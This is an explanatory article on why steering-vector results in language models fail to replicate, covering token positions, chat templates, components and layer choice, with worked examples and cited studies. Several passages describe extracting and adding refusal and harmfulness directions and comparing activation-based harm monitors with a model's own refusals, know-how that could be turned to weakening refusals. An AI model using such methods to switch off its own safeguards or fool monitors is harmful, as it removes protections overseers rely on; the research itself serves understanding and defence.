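# Why a steering-vector result can fail to replicate

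## What a steering-vector result claims

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, in order to change its behaviour in a chosen way. For example, different vectors can make a chat model refuse harmless requests or write more cheerfully. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It doesn't require retraining the model, and Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that it usually needs less data than retraining would. It also interests researchers because it may show how a model represents a concept. If adding a particular direction reliably produces refusal, the model may represent refusal as that direction.

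A steering-vector result may fail to replicate when another researcher uses the same method on a different layer, a different word of the prompt or a different model. How much that failure counts against the original paper depends on what the paper claimed, and steering-vector papers make claims of very different strength.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers set during training. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. An output step converts the transformed vector at the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

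Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual description of how information passes between their layers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes an output from it and adds that output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The attention part of a layer also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not the reverse, so the last token of a question can hold information about the whole question.

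An activation h is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer l for the token at one position t. A model with 32 layers processing a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activations in the residual stream alone, and the components inside each layer produce more. To get a single activation for a prompt, someone has to pick a layer and a token position, or average over several.

### From contrast prompts to a changed answer

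To make a refusal vector, a researcher collects contrast prompts: say, 100 harmful requests that the model turns down and 100 harmless ones that it answers. The researcher runs all of them, records h at the same layer and the same token position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h on positive prompts) − mean(h on negative prompts)

The steering vector v is the difference in means between the two sets. Anything that varies haphazardly within both sets, such as topic, tends to cancel out, but every systematic difference between them stays in v, wanted or not. If the harmful requests are also ruder, for example, v contains some rudeness.

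Steering then means running the model on a new prompt, stopping at a chosen layer and token position, and replacing the activation:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes h away from the concept. The remaining layers process the altered h as they would an unaltered one.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, show how many decisions those two lines leave out. They gave Llama-2-7b-Chat questions with two answer options, only one of which displayed a trait, and shuffled the option labels so that the vector would not simply encode "A" against "B". They recorded the residual stream at the token of the answer option and took the difference in means. They then added the vector at the last token position of layer 13, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how far the model's preference moved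 towards the trait. For a second model, Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, they used layer 21. They chose each layer by sweeping over all of the model's layers. The effect varied between inputs, even on questions of the same kind as those that produced the vector. On several of their 40 datasets, steering moved the preference the wrong way for almost half of the inputs. On those datasets, "the vector works" described the average effect across inputs, at one layer and over one range of strengths.

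Researchers also read activations without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in h and uses the weighted sum to predict the concept. The steering vector v can also supply the weights. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation and lists the words that score highest. This list reveals only part of what the activation holds.

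### Three claims under one name

A claim to have found a refusal vector may mean that a researcher can read refusal from the activation, that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, or that this direction is the model's own representation of refusal. Researchers slide easily from one meaning to another. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability should adopt the standards of causal inference, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take roughly half of those claims to mean more than the method supported. Some of that is probably convention, as the paper acknowledges, since only some readers take "encodes" to be a causal word.

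**Reading the concept from the activation** is a claim about correlation. To support it, a probe must predict the concept on prompts not used to train it, and there must be some evidence that it tracks the concept rather than something that often occurs with it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one check, the control task, in which the experimenter assigns random labels to words and tests whether the probe learns those too. If it does, it may be memorising words.

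A probe can be highly accurate and still respond to a companion feature. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with restaurant reviews. Let T be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 otherwise, and let N record the same for the food. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. Both sort the reviews perfectly by service, because the second probe gives 1 or 1.5 to every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 to every other review. But if someone rewrites the sentence about the food from praise to criticism, only the second probe's output changes.

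Klein found the same thing in real models. Klein trained readouts of Qwen2.5-7B on reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed nine times in ten. Among the readouts statistically tied with the most accurate one, rewriting only the food sentence moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. When the two opinions varied independently in the training reviews, the shift among the most accurate readouts was 2 to 28 per cent. Klein's readouts included the difference in means, so the warning applies directly to steering vectors.

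**Changing behaviour by changing the activation** is a causal claim, which probing can't establish. Testing it requires intervening on fresh prompts and comparing the results with the model's untouched behaviour and with a random-direction control. The control applies the same intervention with a random vector of equal length, to show what any disturbance would do. Such an experiment supports only the claim that intervening here changes refusal "under tested conditions", as Joshi and colleagues put it.

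In practice, a direction can work well as a readout but poorly for steering. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear readout often recovered a word's parent category reasonably well from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions it identified had only a weak effect on the model's predictions. Two smaller Llama models scored relatively well on both readout and steering. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a linear readout of the truth made no errors, but adding that direction at four strengths produced no ordered change in how often the model answered truthfully. The largest strength was only 8.6 per cent of the typical length of the activation, so this null result applies only to small doses.

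A probe can detect a concept well but steer poorly, partly because it may use any direction that helps it predict, including directions that later layers barely respond to. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large downstream effects, steering improved substantially, most of all in early and middle layers, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

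**Finding the model's own representation** is the strongest claim and the one readers tend to remember. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a paper with both a readout and a steering effect has stronger evidence than a paper with only one. Even both together do not establish this claim. Many different vectors can steer a model almost identically, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, so successful steering does not identify the one the model uses.

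Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map of Toronto, for example, carries information about both the streets and the ink used to print it, but represents only the streets because travellers use only that information to find their way. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives similar conditions for the object at issue here, the residual stream at one layer and position, and adds that the state must be able to misrepresent the feature. This suggests a test for refusal that few steering papers run. When the model mistakenly refuses a harmless question, its activation should lie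 on the "harmful" side of the direction, and moving it back should make the model answer.

Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the vector also works on other kinds of prompt, affects little besides its own concept, and ideally combines predictably with the model's other computations. Removing the direction tests whether the model depends on it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a single direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the language. The paper concludes only that the direction is a useful part of a broader representation.

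### What counts as a replication

The narrowest kind of replication is running the same code on the same model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reserves "replicability" for regenerating an author's exact results and uses "robustness" for findings that hold across different models. If an exact rerun finds no effect, the original result or one of the two set-ups is suspect. Possible causes include a bug, an unreported setting, a lucky random seed, or an unannounced update to the model under the same name.

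Steering-vector experiments often can't be rerun exactly because the original report omits necessary details. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat, on open models, a well-known result about how a language model plans its rhymes. The original report omitted the steering strengths and baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to reconstruct them. They reproduced the shape of the published curve but not the mechanism behind it, and saying so was more useful than just reporting that the result replicated.

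Testing another activation in the same model checks how far the finding extends. A null result at layer 20 doesn't refute a claim about layer 13, though it weakens any suggestion that the vector means the same thing throughout the network.

A replication that changes the method is harder to interpret, because the two methods may be sensitive to different things. Yetman's view of probes is a good rule for reading tools in general. A probe's success is good evidence that the information is present, but its failure is poor evidence of absence, since a more capable system may find what the probe misses. Yetman does count repeated failure by many well-chosen probes as strong, if defeasible, evidence of absence. A failure to steer can refute the claim about behaviour at that setting without affecting the claim about reading.

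Someone replicating a steering-vector result in another model first has to decide what would count as the same finding. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes between models having a component with the same function and having it at the same absolute or relative depth. Trott tracked a simple component, attention heads that look back one token, in small models trained several times from different random starting points. The heads emerged at very similar moments in training, but their positions were less consistent. So failing to find a concept at the layer number used in the original model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

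A replicator working with a separately trained model has to compute the steering vector afresh rather than copy it, because the individual numbers in an activation need not mean the same thing in both models. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

### The same concept at two layers

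An invented example with two-number activations shows how a correct calculation can yield a misleading null. At layer A, the mean activation is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so the difference in means is v = (2, 0). Adding v at strength 1 to the harmless mean gives (3, 1), the harmful mean. The vector also works as a readout. Multiplying its entries by the matching entries of each mean and adding the products gives 2×3 + 0×1 = 6 for the harmful mean and 2×1 + 0×1 = 2 for the harmless one.

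At layer B, the mean is (2, 4) for the harmful requests and (2, 1) for the harmless ones. A replicator who uses v from layer A gets a score of 2×2 + 0×4 = 4 for the harmful requests and 2×2 + 0×1 = 4 for the harmless ones, and so reports that refusal is absent at layer B. Yet the difference in means at layer B is (0, 3), which gives scores of 12 and 3 and separates the two sets. Steering with the old vector also fails, because it moves the harmless mean from (2, 1) to (4, 1), increasing its distance from the harmful mean from 3 to 3.6.

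Ordinary additions by the layers in between are enough to cause this. On average, those layers added (−1, 3) on harmful requests and (1, 0) on harmless ones, which removed the difference in the first number and created one in the second. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the residual stream persists until some layer deletes it, and they saw hints that certain components do this. Braun cites evidence that directions often keep part of their meaning from layer to layer, so a vector borrowed from another layer will more often give a weakened result than exactly zero. A weakened result is harder to diagnose because it looks the same as a small effect.

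To repeat a steering-vector result, then, a replicator has to match at least these choices:

- the exact model and version, and the template that formats its prompts
- the component, layer and token position that supply the activation
- the contrast prompts, and the formula that turns their activations into a vector
- the layer and token positions that receive the vector
- the steering strength, and whether it multiplies the raw vector or one rescaled to a standard length
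- the tool that reads the result, and the data used to train that tool
- the rule for scoring success, the controls, and the number of settings tried before the reported one

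## Which token and which component the activation comes from

Activations at two tokens a few places apart in the same prompt can hold quite different information. A replicator who uses the wrong token may find nothing, or may find a different concept and mistake it for the original. The component matters too, because the residual stream at a layer and the output of one part of that layer are different vectors.

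### Why tokens in the same prompt differ

Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the token's residual stream. So of the tokens in a request such as "How do I bake a cake?", only the last one, the question mark, can hold information about the whole request.

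The tokens after the request can hold that information too. Software wraps each request in a chat template, a fixed text with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The closing tokens are the same for every request, so if their activations differ between two prompts, attention must have brought the difference there from earlier tokens. The model also uses each token's final activation to predict the next token, which is only a template marker at the end of the request but is the first word of the reply at the last template token. A decision to refuse must therefore be readable at the last template token, at least in the final layer, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, but it need not be readable any earlier.

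In a left-to-right language model, template tokens before the request can't attend to it, so their activations are identical for every prompt and the difference in means is exactly zero. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reads these tokens as well as the ones after the request, but diffusion language models generally let every token attend to every other. A replication in a left-to-right model therefore can't get a usable steering vector from the tokens before the request.

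### The usual reading positions

Most experiments take the activation at the last token of the request or of the template, or average it over many tokens, often those of the answer.

The last token of the request varies from prompt to prompt, so a vector computed from its activations can reflect differences in punctuation. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, drew harmful requests from one popular dataset and harmless ones from another. All the harmful requests ended in punctuation, against 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, and a classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before computing anything. Otherwise, a "harm" vector taken from the last token would partly have represented punctuation.

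The last template token is the same in every prompt, which removes the most direct version of this problem, though attention can still carry information about the full stop to that position. The position only exists if the replicator applies the template. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer tested classifiers that read the final token with and without the template, setting each threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless prompts were wrongly flagged. On average, the classifiers caught 91 per cent of harmful prompts with the template and 69 per cent without it. A replicator who forgot the template would have found a real but weaker effect, which is easy to mistake for a partial replication.

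Averaging suits properties that show up at many tokens, such as the language of a text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from vectors averaged over all tokens than from the last token alone. The evidence is more mixed in *EPSVec* (2026), which uses vectors to generate synthetic data resembling a private dataset. On film reviews, averaging raised a score for resemblance to real text from 66.5 to 72.3, but at the same privacy setting the last token did slightly better on a second measure.

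Averaging over tokens is a bad choice for a concept that appears at only one token. If the activations for the two sets of prompts differ by 2 at one token out of 50 and nowhere else, their averages differ by only 0.04. Averages over an answer also depend on its length. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of several steering vectors had been active while a model wrote a text. Accuracy was close to chance at the earliest tokens and much higher at later ones, so averaging over the first few words could miss a signal that averaging over a page would find. An average over answers also reflects their wording, so if one set consists of refusals, the vector will include whatever the model computes while apologising.

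### Harmfulness and refusal a few tokens apart

The clearest case of token position changing the concept comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse noticeably fewer harmful requests when the closing template tokens are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, at least in some cases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore compared the activation at the last token of the request with the one at the last token of the template.

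Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell whether an activation tracks harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of activations at each layer and position, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then took harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and measured which cluster each was closer to. A harmful request that the model answered should lie closer to the harmful cluster if the activation tracks harmfulness, and closer to the harmless cluster if it tracks refusal.

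The exceptions tended to sort by harmfulness at the last token of the request, but sorted by what the model did at the last template token. The researchers also checked the other template tokens after the request and the last few tokens before them. In averages over the middle layers, the last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of exception sorted by harmfulness in all the models.

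*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that clustering can't settle the matter. The model may have misclassified the exceptions, in which case the last template token would also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.1, which puts them about 84 degrees apart, close to a right angle. Yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so a replicator who only counted refusals could have mistaken one for the other.

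To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as help making a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

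This half of the test is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a vector with no effect would also have left the answer unchanged. The other half is more informative. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a plainly dangerous request, adding the refusal direction changed the model's reply from "Certainly" to "No", so the model denied that the request was dangerous. This is much easier to explain if the direction favours words that typically open a refusal than if it represents harmfulness.

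The separation largely held up when Mishra and colleagues tested it on 15 models from four developers. They used Latent Guard, a classifier built by Zhao and colleagues that scores a prompt by whether its activations are more similar to those of the average harmful prompt or the average harmless one. To test whether this score follows the prompt or the model's own decision, they compared pairs of models on only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. The two models' decisions on those prompts are opposite, so a score that depends only on the prompt can't follow both. Their statistic is 0 for such a score and about 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. For Latent Guard, the statistic was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last template token.

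Vectors built with better labels still scored poorly when taken from the wrong token position. Mishra and colleagues also built vectors explicitly for refusal, some by contrasting prompts the model had refused with prompts it had answered. On a second set of prompts, these vectors scored 0.44 to 0.48 at the last template token but no more than 0.15 at the last token of the request.

The label "harmfulness" may still overstate what Latent Guard reads at the end of the request. When Mishra and colleagues reworded prompts so that harmful ones sounded innocent and harmless ones sounded alarming, Latent Guard ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 65 per cent of the time. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, trained on the same examples, did so 75 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the same token reached 81 per cent, so the activation held more information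 than Latent Guard extracted, but a classifier using a general-purpose numerical summary of the text did about as well as the probe. The label "refusal" also needs qualifying, because in the early layers the last template token was as unconnected to the model's decision as the request token was. The connection began to grow only 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the model.

Whether the activation comes from the last token of the request or the last template token can reverse a paper's conclusion. Mishra and colleagues ran Latent Guard at both positions, with the same formula and the same 200 training prompts, and let it raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did. It caught 23 per cent of the reworded harmful prompts at the last request token and 44 per cent at the last template token, while the model's refusals caught 32 per cent. Reading activations therefore seems a worse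 safeguard than the model's refusals if the activations come from the request token, but a better one if they come from the template token.

High accuracy doesn't show that a replicator has recovered the original vector. In the four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from the last template token and another from the largest value each number in the activation reached across all tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were 73 degrees apart on average. They were mostly different but still related, since random directions in a space of this size are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The fitting formulas also differed slightly, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the same two formulas gave directions only 9 degrees apart in a related comparison. Even so, when tested on activations read the other way, each direction ranked a harmful prompt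 above a harmless one at least 91 per cent of the time.

### Searching for the position

No template token works best for every concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) built vectors for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of their contrast prompts opened with an instruction, such as to personify someone afraid of marriage, and the others did not. The researchers kept the prompts and the extraction formula fixed and changed only which of the last four template tokens supplied the activation. The table gives the percentage of concepts they steered successfully.

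| Token that supplied the activation | Fears | Moods | Average of all five concept classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the assistant's header | 74.5 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| New line | 12.1 | 96.9 | 39.9 |

Earlier work on the same concepts took activations from the marker that closes the header. Moods appear almost perfectly steerable and fears hardly steerable at all when the activations come from that token, but the difference disappears when they come from two tokens earlier. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar trend with other extraction formulas, including the difference in means. They then chose, for each layer, the token with the most attention to the opening instruction, and the average success rate rose to 78.2 per cent. These results fit the idea that attention carries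 a concept to particular tokens, which differ between concepts.

Other researchers have searched for the position by testing candidates. To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and every template token after the instruction. For Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five such tokens, this gives 160 candidate vectors. They selected one by its causal effect on refusal rather than by how well it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

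A reader of their online write-up repeated the result on several models but had a lot of trouble with Llama 3, where it worked only on some narrow prompts. One of the authors replied that selecting the direction was the most finicky part of the method and the one they were least satisfied with. The author then specified the last token at layer 12 for the 8B model and the fifth token from the end at layer 37 for the 70B model.

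A reader could not have worked out those settings from the difference-in-means formula. If a search picked the position and the paper doesn't report it, the description of the method is incomplete. It would also help to report how the other candidates did. If 40 of the 160 work, a replicator can be off by a token and still see the effect. If only one works, the original data predict failure at all the others.

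### When the template moves the position

The author's coordinates for Llama 3 came with a condition. They assumed a particular prompt template, with two new lines at the end. In Llama 3 those two new lines form a single token, and leaving it out shifts every position counted from the end:

| Position from the end | With the final new lines | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | the new lines | marker that closes the header |
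| 2nd | marker that closes the header | the word "assistant" |
| 3rd | the word "assistant" | marker that opens the header |
| 4th | marker that opens the header | marker that ends the user's turn |
| 5th | marker that ends the user's turn | last token of the request |

A replicator who used the 70B coordinates without the new lines would read the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that their models represent harmfulness instead of refusal. The code would run without an error, and the resulting vector might well separate the two sets of prompts.

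Such shifts are more likely with newer models, because many can write out their reasoning before they reply. Mishra and colleagues ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, which made the template end in an empty thinking block. Gemma 4's template ends in a similar empty section. These extra tokens push the last token of the request further from the end of the prompt. With reasoning switched on, the last template token comes before the reasoning, not the reply, and whether the model will refuse may not yet be determined at that point.

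Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Two consecutive newlines may be one token in one model and two in another. Padding is another common cause. Software often processes prompts in batches and pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens to match the longest. If the padding goes at the end, "the last token" is a real token only in the longest prompt.

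In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) computed vectors for whether a model treats a prompt as a test. Reading at a fixed index often gave them padding or the end-of-text token, so they reset the index for each model so that it always landed on the closing parenthesis of the chosen answer option. Describing a position by its role is safer than giving a number. Printing the token at that position for a few prompts takes a minute and catches most of these errors.

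### Which component supplies the activation

Even with the token and layer settled, "the activation" can mean several vectors. Each layer of a typical transformer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the residual stream:

h_mid = h_before + attention output

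h_after = h_mid + MLP output

Both Llorente-Saguer and Mishra and colleagues read the residual stream after each layer. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, instead monitor the MLP output. Because averages of sums are sums of averages, the differences in means add up in the same way:

difference in h_after = difference in h_before + difference in attention output + difference in MLP output

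Suppose earlier layers have already created a mean difference of (2, 0) between harmful and harmless prompts. In the current layer, attention adds the same vector to both sets on average, and the MLP adds a difference of (0, 1). The difference in the residual stream after the layer is then (2, 1). Someone who measures the attention output finds no difference, and someone who measures the MLP output finds a vector at right angles to the earlier difference. All three measurements are correct, because a component's output contains only what that component adds. A null result there is therefore no evidence that the stream lacks the concept.

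Component outputs are better for finding out how a concept gets to a token. Only attention can bring in information from other tokens, so if a difference first appears in the attention output at the last template token, it came from earlier in the prompt. If it first appears in the MLP output, the MLP computed it from information already at that token. Some models rescale component outputs before adding them to the stream, and in those models the sum above only works if one reads the outputs after the rescaling.

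The residual stream after one layer is also the stream before the next, so a layer number can be ambiguous. Mishra and colleagues number the initial token vectors as layer 0, so their layer 12 is the output of the twelfth layer. The widely used Transformers software library numbers its list of hidden states the same way, but it numbers the layers themselves from zero, so code that records the output of its layer 12 gets the output of the thirteenth layer. Two researchers can therefore both report "layer 12, residual stream" after reading different vectors.

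## Which layer the vector is taken from and added to

Reading or steering one layer away from the intended one is often harmless, because a single layer usually changes the residual stream only a little, but sometimes it ruins the result. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to improve its answers to mathematics problems. Without a vector, the model averaged 14.3 per cent on six benchmarks. With one, it averaged 35.5 per cent at layer 22, 20.9 at layer 23, 21.1 at layer 24 and 38.2 at layer 25. They traced the dip at layers 23 and 24 to the way those layers' vectors passed through a normalisation step in layer 25. A replicator who used layer 23 instead of layer 22 by mistake would have lost about two thirds of the improvement.

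The Transformers library's two numbering schemes differ by one, so a researcher can easily take a vector from one activation, add it to the next and write "layer 14" for both. In most models, the last entry in the library's list of hidden states has also already been normalised, so it no longer matches the raw stream. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* uses a library that avoids the ambiguity by calling the stream before a given layer "resid_pre" and the stream after it "resid_post".

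### Too early, too late, or without effect

Even with the layer numbering right, a vector can fail because of where the layer falls in the computation. Suppose a model's activation at the last token consists of two numbers, and the output step uses only the second, as the score for "Paris" over "London". Through layer 9, the average activations for Paris prompts and London prompts are the same, so there is no vector to extract. At layer 10, attention copies the city from earlier tokens into the first number, which makes the difference in means (2, 0). Layer 15 adds the first number to the second, so from then on the difference is (2, 2).

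Adding (2, 0) at layer 12 makes "Paris" more likely because layer 15 passes the change on to the second number. Adding the same vector at layer 18 has no effect because no later layer uses the first number. A linear probe on the first number alone still separates the two sets of prompts perfectly at layer 18.

In real models, early layers can be hard to steer even when they hold the concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* estimated how many independent directions in an activation have much influence on the output. In four models with activations of several thousand numbers, the estimate was 8 to 13 directions in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. In early layers, the direction that best promoted a concept in one context was also almost at right angles to the best direction for the same concept in another context, so no single vector can suit both. The best directions for different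 contexts were more similar in later layers, but the similarity stayed low in most of the models.

Adding the vector at late layers can have the opposite problem, because the model may already have used the relevant information. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, adding concept vectors throughout Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56 on a measure of how well the intervention changed the model's predictions. Using only layers 1 to 10 scored 0.40, but layers 12 to 21 scored 0.04 and layers 21 to 30 scored 0.002, which is consistent with this explanation.

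The layers where a steering vector works depend on what the vector represents and which token it is added to. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and two other models prompts such as "Two months from March is". Vectors that replaced the starting month with another, added at the token for that month, worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Vectors that replaced the model's predicted answer, added at the last token, worked in roughly the last third. The same split appeared with days of the week and clock times.

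Some information that probes can read from a model seems not to affect its output, although that conclusion can depend on the intervention. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small models on sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested a bracket was, but interventions on the corresponding directions in the residual stream showed that the models didn't need them to do the task. Interventions inside the attention calculation, however, showed that the same information helped determine where attention went.

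### Predicting the layer from the output step

Testing every layer takes time, and Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a shortcut based on the logit lens. It needs a set of prompts that each have one correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of". The researcher applies the model's output step to the activation at layer l and counts how often the correct token comes first:

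A_lin(l) = share of prompts whose correct token scores highest in W_U · LayerNorm(h_l)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for each vocabulary token, and LayerNorm rescales the activation as the model does before its final prediction. Measuring A_lin requires no training. For comparison, Billa trained a small neural network to correct the activation before the output step and called the resulting accuracy A_mlp.

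The two measures define three regimes:

- **A_mlp is low.** The activation does not hold the concept yet, and according to Billa no steering method can work.
- **A_mlp is high but A_lin is low.** The activation holds the concept in a form that the output step can't use. A difference-in-means vector should fail, though other methods might succeed.
- **A_lin is high.** A difference-in-means vector should work.

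Billa tested Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers run from 0 to 25, on five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies. A_lin was zero in all five families from layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The trained network gave some correct answers much earlier, and at layer 5 it was right for 91 per cent of sequence prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,".

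The effect of steering varied with A_lin across layers. Billa computed a vector from London to Paris and added it at layer 22, which changed the model's completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle layer and a common default choice, left the completion unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 but failed at the middle layer, 8.

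The distinction between the first two regimes is less certain. Billa writes that A_mlp exceeded 0.7 at layer 15 in all five families, but the results table shows no value above 0.65 at any layer for word forms or analogies. Even when one network fails to find a concept, some steering method may still work. A vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at layer 0 raised the mathematics score from 14.3 to 35.1 per cent, although improving a long solution is very different from changing the name of a city.

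Billa's strongest correlations are about which concepts a vector can steer, not which layer to use. Billa took 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and compared each concept's highest A_lin at any layer with its largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, where 1 means both measures rank the concepts in the same order. Part of this agreement comes from concepts that score near zero on both. Among concepts with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but at least 0.84 in the other three models.

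A high A_lin does not guarantee that steering will work for an individual concept either. For odd and even numbers, Gemma-2-2B's peak A_lin was 0.27, yet steering changed the probability of the target word by less than 0.01. When Billa applied the output step to the steering vector, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target. This check takes little compute, and someone replicating a result could run it before concluding that a concept is missing.

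The evidence for choosing a layer is weaker. Across the 26 layers and five families in Gemma-2-2B, A_lin and the steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.78. But both rise with depth, and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate. Once Billa controlled for the layer number, the figure was 0.51, and for geography alone it was 0.37, which could be chance. (The 0.78 and the 0.51 are different kinds of correlation, so the size of the drop is only approximate.)

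Choosing the layer with the highest A_lin worked well when the final layer, where the measure behaves oddly, was excluded. It gave at least 99.6 per cent of the best available effect in every family. When the final layer was included, it had the highest A_lin for geography, but steering there gave almost none of the effect. Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, did nearly as well without any measurement. It gave 79 per cent of the best effect for geography, 92 per cent for arithmetic and almost all of it for the other three families. For single-word answers in this model, then, using A_lin to choose the layer is only a little better than always steering at a late layer.

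### What a vector can do in the last layer

Late steering suits single-word answers because the model does little further computation before scoring the possible next tokens. If the output step were exactly linear, adding v at the end of the model would add W_U · v to the scores, giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty whatever the prompt. Normalisation makes this only approximately true, but a vector can still succeed in the last layer by shifting the scores of particular tokens, without representing anything as broad as its label suggests.

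Sinii and colleagues' vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, layer 27, raised the average score from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent, about half of the gain from retraining the whole model. When they applied the logit lens to the vector, "To" ranked first, and the vector changed probabilities mostly at the first token of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top-ranked word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

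A vector that makes a model start its answer with "To" is still useful, but it is poor evidence that the last layer has a direction for mathematical reasoning. Most of the benefit would probably vanish in a replication whose template already supplied the first words of the answer. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors, so their result doesn't show how often difference-in-means vectors behave like this. But the argument about the output step applies to both kinds, and putting the favoured word in the prompt is an easy control.

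Vectors at the other layers worked differently from the last-layer vector. By the end of the model, the average changes they caused had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only around 0.21 with the change from the last-layer vector.

### The layer that reads best

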